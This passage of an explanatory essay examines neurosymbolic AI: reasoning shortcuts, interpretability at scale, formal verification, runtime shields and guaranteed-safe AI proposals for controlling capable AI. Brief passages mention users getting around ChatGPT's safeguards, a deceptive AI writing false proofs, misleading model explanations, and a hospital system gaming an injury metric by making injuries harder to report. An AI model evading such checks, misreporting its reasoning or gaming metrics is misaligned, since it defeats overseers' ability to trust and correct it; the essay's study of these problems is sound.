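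Leakage can go undetected by a test that would expose an ordinary shortcut. An auditor who checks the backwards bit-reader against labelled images will find the mistake immediately, but the leaky "red light" detector will pass. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person sees 0.20, correctly decides there is no red light and changes the value to 0, the car no longer brakes for the pedestrian.

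A system that learns its rules as well as its concepts can go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. According to the 2025 overview, such systems can have far more shortcuts than systems with fixed rules. Labelling the concepts can make them accurate, but the system may still learn the wrong rules.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train the network on examples labelled with the concepts they contain. Bortolotti and colleagues call this the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts. But labelling is expensive, and a flexible network might learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and the wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million. Poor labels also limit the benefit. In the driving experiment, many examples had wrong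 labels for the concepts needed to decide on a left turn, and the network never learned those concepts properly.

Much less labelling may be enough if the examples are well chosen. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gives the network a few typical examples of each concept and has it classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. In the most encouraging results in this literature, a single labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on the addition task with missing pairs, and from 25% to 94% on a task about patterns of coloured shapes. But the method depends on examples of a concept resembling each other, which is more plausible for a handwritten 7 than for "the road is clear". It also improved the concepts in the driving task but, according to the 2025 overview, didn't remove every shortcut there.

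Engineers can instead add rules or tasks that break the symmetry. If a rule states that a light cannot be red and green at once, a network that labels pedestrians "red light" will violate it whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This takes little work, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first, and some rules, such as those of addition, can't be made stricter without changing their meaning.

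In one experiment, adding a second task raised concept scores from about zero, when systems learned only to add a few pairs of digits, to between 98 and 100, when they had to both add and multiply the same pairs. But it is easy to misjudge whether a set of tasks is enough to rule out incorrect readings of the digits. The 2025 overview wrongly says that only the correct reading fits a system's two training examples, 4 and 5 (sum 9, product 20) and 3 and 2 (sum 5, product 6). A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets every sum and product right, because neither depends on the order of the digits. To rule out this swap, the engineers would also have to train the system to identify which digit in each pair is larger.

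Software can do this checking more reliably. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that estimates, before anyone trains a network on a task, how many shortcuts the task allows. The program needs a precise list of the concepts and rules, so it suits a traffic controller much better than a general-purpose assistant.

Methods that need no labels have a mixed record. One is to make the network reconstruct its input from the concepts it reports. This catches a network that reads both 2 and 4 as "4", because that concept no longer determines which digit to draw, but not one that consistently swaps them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. In the addition task with missing pairs, no single remedy worked well for any of the three systems. Combining concept labels, reconstruction and a penalty for using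 too few concepts raised the concept score to 96 for DeepProbLog and 99 for the logic tensor network, but only to 47 for semantic loss.

### Systems that know which symbols to doubt

Engineers who cannot remove a shortcut may still be able to detect it. Ordinary hybrids often assign high probabilities to the wrong concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks on the same task and reward them for interpreting the concepts differently. One network might label both red lights and pedestrians "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Both networks lead to the right action, but averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 50%. The networks all label green lights the same way, because the task allows only one interpretation of them. A user can therefore see from the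 averaged probabilities which symbols to distrust.

A single network usually cannot express this kind of doubt, because many hybrids treat concepts as independent. When the bit-reader is shown a 1 followed by a 0, it should split its probability between "10" and "01", which both give the answer "different". If it treats the bits separately and gives each a 50% chance of being 1, it also puts 25% on "11" and 25% on "00", so half of its probability is on readings that give the wrong answer. Averaging several networks avoids this, because each network settles on a consistent reading.

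BEARS made confidence a better guide to concept quality in three kinds of hybrid and on four datasets, including the driving scenes. It requires training several networks, though five to ten are enough according to the 2025 overview. A newer method achieves similar or better results with one more complex network. Neither method corrects the concepts. The ambulance could stop cautiously when there is a 50% chance of a pedestrian, but it would then also stop at the red lights it was supposed to ignore. The uncertainty is probably more useful during development, when engineers can use it to decide which concepts to label. Asking people about the most uncertain concepts improved the systems with fewer labels than standard methods of choosing questions.

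People can also correct symbols after training. Someone who notices that a network has swapped two concepts can swap the names back, but renaming can't separate concepts the network has merged, as in the car that calls everything a red light. Marra and colleagues suggest letting users correct individual concepts as the system runs. This requires users who understand the concepts and have time to check them, and a passenger in a moving car doesn't have that time.

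### A symbol that people can check

Defenders of hybrids can accept nearly all of this and still argue that an explicit symbol is useful. The log still records the symbolic steps accurately, so if a stop was a mistake, an engineer knows that either the rule or the symbol was wrong and can examine each separately. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued similarly that even if nobody can say what all the nodes in a large probabilistic model mean, people know how the program reasons with them, whereas with a neural network they would have to discover that too.

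In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that AI agents should have several readable checkpoints between input and output, each of which affects everything that follows. For example, an agent handling a customer's complaint would have to fill in a refund amount before it could pay anything. A person or program could inspect and change the amount, and the change would be certain to affect the payment. Yang contrasts this with tools that interpret an ordinary network from outside, which may find a mistake without providing a reliable way to correct it. The paper does not test such a system.

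A labelled node is easier for people to check than a neuron. In a hybrid, an auditor knows where to look for "pedestrian", can test it against a thousand labelled photographs, and can often repair it by retraining one component. In a pure network, the auditor first has to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to pedestrians. But labels help only if someone checks them, and the experiments show that the symbols can be wrong even when the final answers are right.

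Some symbols are also easier to check than others. Anyone can compare a refund amount with the receipt. But if the same agent has a symbol called "customer is telling the truth", there may be no set of correct answers to compare it with, and an auditor would then learn little more from the label than from an arbitrary name like G0034.

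## Would a symbolic system stay understandable once it was large and capable?

People could probably trace any single decision of a large symbolic system, but they might not understand the whole system or be able to predict what it would do next. The symbolic models that look readable today are mostly small. A few large ones exist, but they took enormous effort to build or maintain, and none came close to the general ability of a modern language model.

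### Five parts or a trillion

One commenter on Wentworth's post about labels agreed with his main point but thought he had overlooked size. If deep learning needs 5,000 unlabelled parts to solve a problem and a more structured method needs only 5, the structured model is obviously easier to understand. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, the structured model is still a thousand times smaller, but probably nobody can understand either one. The commenter expected a structured model with general intelligence to have billions of parts, most of them unlabelled because software had inferred them from data.

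In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, size can matter more than the type of model. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree, both types with a reputation for transparency, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A looser standard requires only that each part have an intuitive explanation, as a step in a decision tree does if it picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

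A large decision tree can pass the looser test and fail the strict one. Suppose a tree asks 20 yes-or-no questions before it recommends a treatment. Anyone can follow one patient's path through it, because the path has only 20 steps. But the full tree has 2²⁰ endpoints, about a million, and nobody can keep them all in mind. The path is enough to explain a past decision, but an engineer who wants to know whether the system will ever recommend something terrible has to understand the whole tree.

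Two other commenters on Wentworth's post disagreed about which of these matters. A researcher in program synthesis, where software writes programs, noted that people had already converted some neural networks into decision trees, and considered it a victory to be able to trace a decision through one. The other replied that a tree approximating GPT-3 would still be very hard to predict in a new situation without running it. Both can be right, because tracing helps people investigate an accident after it happens, but they need prediction to prevent the first one.

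Readable models have benefits when they are small. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less of the treatment that was protecting them. A doctor reading through 20 written rules would probably notice the strange one about asthma, but to find it among 20 million, someone would have to know what to search for.

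### Does the difficulty come from the world?

Any system that knows a lot about a complicated world may be hard to understand. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky's complaint about the huge grids of numbers inside neural networks. An image network learns to detect shapes and faces because pictures contain them. Text can describe anything, even things that could not exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent far more. 1a3orn predicts that any model as good as GPT-4 at predicting text would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its design.

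1a3orn also argues that matrices may be the most readable option available. Every known generally intelligent system, whether an animal brain or an artificial network, consists of many simple connected units. Brains are much harder to study than matrices, because neurons fire at different times and measuring the strength of even one connection can be a major undertaking. The numbers in a digital network stay fixed, and a researcher can copy them, change them and run the network again.

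The comparison with brains is convincing, but it doesn't cover the generally intelligent systems that advocates of symbolic AI want to build, because none exists yet. 1a3orn admits that the failure of past attempts is not proof. The argument about the world also establishes only a minimum level of complexity. A text model must be complicated enough to represent what people write about, but a given network could be far more complicated, and a better design might remove the excess.

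Cole Wyeth reached a similar conclusion by thinking about learning. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he labels intuitive speculation, he suggests that someone could write a fairly short and elegant algorithm for intelligence, but it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. GPT-3 already fits part of this description, because its training procedure is simple and its weights are unreadable.

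Wyeth cites a theorem by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, on programs that predict the next item in a sequence. Suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence of 0s and 1s that some program of up to n bits generates. Then

K(p) ≥ n − c

where K(p) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes p, and c is a fixed constant. The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence to defeat it. At each step, run p on the sequence so far and write down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong every time. But the program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than p, because it consists of p and an instruction to reverse the answer. A short predictor therefore always fails on some sequence that a fairly short program generates, and a predictor that learns all the sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

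This is strong evidence that a very capable predictor has to be large, but a large thing can still be readable. Nobody could summarise a telephone directory in a few lines, but anyone can look up a number in it. To argue that a large predictor would also look like noise, Wyeth adds that a fully compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. But engineers don't have to compress a system that far. They could accept a longer and slower program in exchange for repeated, recognisable structure, though it is unclear how much longer and slower it would be.

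Wyeth thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably lead to safer algorithms, mainly because people could choose more wisely what the system optimises. But he objects to the idea that short, elegant source code makes the resulting AI safe.

### What happened to XCON and Cyc

In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called XCON to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Its if-then rules could be read one at a time. An early version had 772 rules in 1980. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200, of which about half changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and started to write a successor in it.

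Readable rules can be hard to change because of how they interact. In a program like XCON, a rule takes effect whenever its conditions match the current state of the order, and it then changes that state, which may trigger other rules. With 772 rules there are about 300,000 pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but a programmer who adds or changes a rule has to find the ones affected that do.

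XCON shows that a system made entirely of readable rules can do its job well and still become hard for its own developers to modify after a few years. DEC said that XCON saved it about $40 million a year. XCON's record doesn't show that a neural network would have been easier to maintain. Many of the rules changed because DEC's products did, so engineers would have had to keep retraining a network too.

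Cyc, Lenat's common-sense reasoning program, was thousands of times larger. Lenat and Marcus describe a team of about 50 people who checked each statement by hand. Larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. Cyc's specialised reasoning modules grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100. Often the team found that Cyc was too slow on a new task, asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and then added a module.

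Good abstractions kept Cyc much smaller than it could have been. Stating that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken about 100 million separate rules. The team instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule to assume that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other. Software also flagged new statements that seemed to contradict old ones. Often both were true in different contexts, such as different years.

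Even so, Cyc was too large for one person to realistically read in full. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts its size at 30 million rules and its cost at $200 million. A person working full time and spending ten seconds on each rule would need about 42 years to read them all. Liu concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and showed no evidence of general intelligence.

Cyc is good evidence that a symbolic system with tens of millions of rules can still give a complete record of how it reached each conclusion. It provides little evidence about whether a readable system can also be highly capable, because Cyc was not highly capable itself. Entering its knowledge by hand may have limited it, and advocates of hybrids now mostly reject that approach. But if a hybrid learned its own rules, people would no longer read every rule before it was added, as they did with Cyc.

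Some very large programs are both useful and reasonably well understood. A researcher in probabilistic programming cited the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which simulate physical objects and light. No one person understands all of either program, but their designers divided them into parts that different engineers can understand. The designers could also work from established theories of motion and optics. There is no comparable theory for most everyday knowledge, such as when a white suit would look out of place or which trick to try on a difficult inequality.

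### AlexNot's short programs

AlexNot, a small recent system, is better evidence for symbolic learning than Cyc is. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it solves visual puzzles without a neural network. The puzzles come from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers cannot write the answers in beforehand.

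AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts with candidate programs, keeps varying the more promising ones, and favours simple ones that fit the examples well. For example, "mirror the grid" is much shorter than a list of where every coloured square should go, and it works on new grids too. A person can read the winning program and see exactly what rule AlexNot found.

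AlexNot alone solved 13.33% of the benchmark's public puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They report that it did better than either system alone. The two percentages come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them does not measure what NVARC contributed. The combined system is less transparent than AlexNot alone, because NVARC's answers come without a readable program.

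These scores show that purely symbolic systems can handle some new problems, although other systems do far better. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December 2026 with a score of 91.25% on hidden grid puzzles. Case and Danger themselves do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

A puzzle benchmark cannot show whether a readable system stays readable as it grows. AlexNot writes a separate small program for each puzzle, and the puzzles are designed to require only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and same or different. Most people can solve most of them, typically in a few minutes. A system that helped run a hospital would have to combine thousands of facts about drugs, patients, staff and law, and its rules would interact as XCON's did. AlexNot's success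 is compatible with Wyeth's argument, because the shortest program for a simple rule can be clear even if the shortest program for everything a doctor knows would look like noise.

### How far people can read a neural network

A large symbolic system should be compared with a large network studied using the best available interpretability tools, and those tools have improved. 1a3orn notes that by 2023 researchers had found individual neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single activation, one of the numbers it computes as it runs. They had also fully worked out how some very small networks did their calculations.

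Later work moved from single neurons to features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to appear when a particular concept is present. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of the company's Claude models. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence of what a feature means than a label in a diagram, because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour.

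But a list of features doesn't explain everything a model does. Wyeth saw a trend by 2025 towards pragmatism, or even pessimism, about fully understanding how networks work. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* calls current models opaque and says that when they misbehave, developers get no error message pointing to the cause and simply retrain them on different data. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial reason to describe the problem as serious and solvable. Critics of deep learning also complain that newer models are opaque. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by OpenAI's model but disappointed that outsiders knew so little about how it worked, which made him less sure of what it could do and what new risks it might bring.

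People can also read the text a model writes as it works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a newer benchmark of small interactive games whose rules players must discover. The test setup let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in an abbreviated line beginning "L8: hub q2". Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating".

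Notes like these are symbols in a working system, and an observer who learns the abbreviations can check them against the game. The notes don't show how the network decided what to write, or whether it relied on them when it chose its next move. Lipton warned in 2016 that a system trained to give explanations people like may produce plausible ones that mislead. Cyc's record is a more dependable explanation because its steps are the reasoning that produced the answer. A network's written reasoning might be just as faithful, but someone has to test whether it is.

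A hybrid gets only part of Cyc's advantage. The essay *limits to legibility* uses AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo's search is easy to read because it is a series of board positions, but its network's evaluation of each position comes from training on a huge number of games and is extremely hard to explain. People could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning but not the most important part. The same applies to any hybrid that leaves most of its knowledge in a network. Its rules may stay short enough to read at any scale because they cover little of what the system knows.

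That can still be enough when the rule covers the decision that matters. An agent might use a huge network to understand a customer's complaint, while one written rule caps refunds at £100. The rule stays readable however large the network becomes. An agent with thousands of such rules would start to have XCON's problem.

### Would anyone build the readable version?

A readable system might be safer and still have no effect, because companies choose the more capable one. This worry came up in the online discussion of why safety researchers pay so little attention to neurosymbolic systems, where one participant doubted that a new company could develop general AI by a different method before the leading laboratories did so with the current one, even if the new method worked.

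Attempts to make neural networks themselves more readable have a similar drawback. One approach is to train a network with most of its connections set to zero, so that each part depends on only a few others. A participant in another online discussion estimated that doing this to a useful degree would take 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computation. Someone who had worked on the method thought the estimate too pessimistic, because the team had focused on making it work at all and had hardly tried to make it efficient. This person also argued that a readable model would be very valuable for studying how such systems think, even if it were one generation behind the best.

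Weaker systems can cause harm too. Lipton points out that a transparent medical model may win doctors' trust in the short term while holding back the larger aim of better health care. Patients are harmed if the transparent model misses cancers that an opaque one would catch. Whether transparency is worth that harm depends on how often people would use it to catch mistakes that testing misses.

Some industries accept that trade-off. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, built its scores on a simple statistical formula and gave interpretability as a reason. One drawback of this transparency is that borrowers who know the score depends on how much of their available credit they use can raise it by asking for a higher limit, without becoming any more likely to repay. Regulators could require readable systems in other fields, but that would be much easier for a credit score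 than for a general-purpose assistant, for which no readable version exists.

The participant who doubted that a start-up could overtake the leading laboratories suggested that it might instead show that its method was safer and caused only a modest delay, and then persuade a large company to adopt the method or buy the start-up. Case and Danger hope to use commercial incentives more directly, by having language models turn parts of themselves into ordinary programs. Part of their argument is that a company may switch to a readable program because it is cheap. AlexNot solved its puzzles for less than a five-thousandth of what comparable systems had cost.

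Structure can also make a system more capable. If engineers build in a correct fact about how the world works, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight, the system has less to learn and people know where that fact is stored. Companies would adopt these improvements even if they had no concern for safety. Astra's notes suggest that some symbolic methods are already spreading because they help models perform better. But a model can benefit from notes that people struggle to read, so commercial pressure alone gives developers little reason to keep them clear.

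## What can be proved about a hybrid system?

Engineers can prove that the symbolic part of a hybrid follows its rules in every situation that a mathematical model allows, which testing cannot establish. The proof does not cover whatever the model leaves out, and in most hybrids that includes mistakes in perception. Some researchers hope to extend proofs to the behaviour of very powerful AI, but a £59 million British programme with that aim has since turned most of its applied work towards cybersecurity.

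### From a rule to a proof

Formal verification starts with a specification. For the car at the junction, engineers might write the rule about pedestrians in temporal logic, a form of logic for statements about how things change over time:

G(pedestrian → brake)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if ... then". The engineers also need a model of what the program can receive and what its commands do. In the simplest model, "pedestrian" and "red light" are each true or false, which gives four cases. To prove the rule, the engineers work through the program to confirm that it gives the brake command in both cases with a pedestrian. Real programs have too many states to list, so verification software checks large groups of them at once.

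Testing cannot prove that a system is safe, because testers only see the cases they try. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

But the proof applies to a real street only if "pedestrian" is true whenever someone is on the crossing, the command applies the brakes, and the computer runs the program as written. Engineers have to support those assumptions in other ways, such as testing and maintenance. Even the assumption about the computer can fail. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

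Within such limits, verification has worked on real machines. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for the British programme, that verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers in an American military research project. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system, and the machines included a manned helicopter. But Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say in *Provably safe systems* that people needed "gargantuan effort" to produce systems like seL4 and their proofs.

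### How a shield looks ahead

A shield that only checked whether an action immediately broke a rule would often step in too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to slow down well before the edge. The shield therefore needs a model of the environment to identify situations in which an accident can no longer be avoided.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, show how this works for a hot-water tank. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The specification is:

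G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and X means "one second later". The second line therefore requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.

The model of the tank is deliberately rough. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out the heater and its energy use, which the learning program has to work out.

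Software then treats the problem as a game with 602 states. Each second, the environment chooses any change in the water level that the model allows, and the controller chooses a valve position. The environment wins if the controller ever breaks a rule. The software marks every state in which a rule is broken, then every state from which the environment can force the controller into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The remaining states are safe, because the controller can stay within them for ever. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a safe state whatever the environment does.

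The results are easy to confirm by hand. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nobody is using water. The worst case is 99 litres when starting from 93, but 100 when starting from 94, so the shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank contains at least 4.

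Within those limits the learning program can take any action, and nobody has to understand how it chooses. The shield can either give the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

A training penalty, like the rule in the car's loss function, only encourages compliance. If a car earns one point for each second it saves and loses 50 points for running a red light, then running a light that will stay red for another 60 seconds earns a net 10 points. A bigger penalty would change that sum but still wouldn't guarantee that the car stops. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the learner whenever the shield corrects it, but they warn that the learner may still choose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to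 stay on.

The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The game counts any such departure from the model as a win for the controller, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The same limit applies to the car's brakes. If the car can slow by 7 metres per second every second, it stops from 50 km/h in about 14 metres, but if snow reduces that rate to 2, it needs about 48. A shield proved correct for a dry road could therefore still let the car hit someone in snow.

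### Ten missed pedestrians

Perception errors cause trouble even when the model of the road is right. Suppose engineers have proved that the car brakes whenever "pedestrian" is true, but the network fails to report a pedestrian once in every 1,000 encounters. Over 10,000 independent encounters, the expected number of misses is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The chance of no misses is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The proof remains valid because "pedestrian" was false in each of the ten cases, so the rule did not require the car to brake. Some of these encounters may end harmlessly, for instance because the car stops for a red light, but a stronger proof of the braking rule would not prevent any of the misses.

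Adding a second sensor might reduce the number of missed pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. The expected number of misses over 10,000 encounters then falls from 10 with one sensor to 0.01 with both. But sensors often fail for the same reason. If heavy rain blinds both in one encounter out of 5,000, the expected number is at least 2, which is at least 200 times the number calculated by assuming independence.

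Engineers could also include the error rate in the model and prove a weaker claim, such as that the car brakes for at least 99.9% of pedestrians. That claim is more useful, but the 99.9% has to come from testing, and very low error rates take a lot of testing to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without an intervention by the test driver suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. That is fairly weak evidence, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, testers would need about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so the result might not last.

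Industrial designs have the same mixture of strict rules and uncertain facts. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a factory robot that fastens screws. Its planner looks up the maximum permitted twisting force, 0.6 newton-metres in the example, and software checks each plan against that limit before the robot moves. Another rule allows the robot to tighten a screw only if its thread matches the hole. A vision model supplies the thread size with a confidence of 0.70. If that figure is accurate, the reported size is wrong three times in ten, so a plan can follow the matching rule and still ruin the part. The planner can refuse to act on facts with low confidence, but someone has to choose the threshold.

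The rule can also be wrong. In the same example, the robot's owners reduce the limit from 0.6 to 0.55 newton-metres after screws repeatedly jam at an angle. Every earlier plan provably respected the old limit, which was too high.

### What can be proved about the network?

If perception is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to verify the network too. Verification usually aims to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input will change the answer. One method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit computes 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the system reports a pedestrian for any output above 0.4, this calculation proves that it will report one for every input in those ranges.

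In a deep network, the ranges often become too wide to be useful because the method does not account for how the numbers are related. If two units both output x and a third subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Exact methods avoid this error, but they may have to check every combination of units being on or off, and 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that guarantees about neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

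The deeper problem is specifying what to prove, and faster computers would not solve it. A robustness proof for one photograph covers slightly brighter or grainier versions of it. To prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the picture shows one, engineers would need an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and they use a network because they have no such definition.

Networks that control machines are more promising, because their inputs are often measured quantities such as speed or voltage. Ammann describes using AI to search for a function that gives every state of a system a number, like height in a bowl. If each of the controller's actions reduces the number, the system has to move towards the bottom, which represents stable operation. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking that it has this property is much easier. In principle, engineers could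 use this to prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, provided their model of the grid is accurate.

Engineers can also restrict a network's outputs without analysing how it works internally. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give zero probability to any output that breaks a rule. Some of these force a language model to follow a particular grammar. A customer-service agent with such a layer could never produce a badly formed refund request, though it could still enter the wrong amount.

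Proofs about separate parts do not automatically provide a proof about the whole system. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods could partly handle the neural and symbolic components separately, but that some combined designs needed adjusted or new methods. Marra and colleagues still listed this as an open research problem in 2026.

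### The cost of considering every possibility

Exact reasoning can be slow even when the symbols are right. The formula for combining a network's outputs with a rule sums over every possible situation in which the rule's condition holds. Two yes-or-no facts give four situations, but 100 give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion situations per second would need about 40 trillion years. Marra and colleagues note that this kind of calculation is #P-hard in general. #P-hard problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that works for all of them.

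Many individual cases are easy, however. If the 100 facts are independent hazards and the car should brake when at least one is present, the probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ... (1 − p₁₀₀)

and a computer needs only about 100 multiplications. The hard cases are those in which complicated rules link the facts to each other. Engineers can convert the rules in advance into a circuit that gives quick answers, but the circuit itself may be impossibly large.

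An approximate probability is often good enough. Some methods compute upper and lower limits on it and tighten them for as long as time allows. If the car should brake whenever the risk exceeds 1%, and the limits are 2% and 30%, it can brake without finishing the calculation. If the limits are 0.1% and 5% when the car has to decide, it needs a default that the engineers chose in advance, such as braking anyway. Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale, but warn that shields need much more computation when they have to reason further ahead. That is a serious limitation for an agent whose actions today could cause harm next month.

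### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro nonetheless want to use proofs to control AI that is more capable than any human. In their proposal, AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets requirements set by people. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any code without one. Devices would work the same way. A DNA synthesiser would not make a molecule, and a drone would not take off, without a proof that the action complied with its rules.

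Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because a correct checker would reject a false proof even if a deceptive AI wrote it. Finding a proof can require searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking one is simple. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a general-purpose proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

They expect that the deployed programs will mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They also expect little loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned. The expectation of little loss is the most doubtful part of the plan, because readable systems such as Cyc and AlexNot give little reason to think that anyone could convert a large language model into verifiable code without losing much of its ability.

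Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call proof the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Kurt Gödel's theorem that anything true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This argument is good for a computer whose every possible state the axioms describe, but weaker for the outside world, because the axioms may allow situations that never occur. For example, if the axioms don't limit how fast people can run, nobody can prove that a car will always stop in time, even if the only exceptions involve pedestrians moving at 200 km/h. And even when a proof of safety exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

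*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with Dalrymple and others, makes a broader proposal with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how reliably the AI meets the specification according to the model. The verifier's guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a complete proof, and the AI can still be a neural network. The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide.

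| Part | A weak version | Stronger versions |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited; a model with a proof that it fits the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties; a complete account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure; a proof short enough for people to read |

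For a self-driving car, the specification would be a rulebook that ranks the rules by priority. The world model would include the car's parts, other road users and the weather. Monitors would check the model's assumptions as the car drove. If the assumptions stopped holding, the car would switch to a backup system with a smaller set of essential rules. This would help with the snow, as long as a monitor detected the slippery road before the car needed to brake.

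### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

Most of the standard objections appear in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Simple substitutes are also risky, because a hospital system that had to keep the number of reported injuries low could do so by making injuries harder to report.

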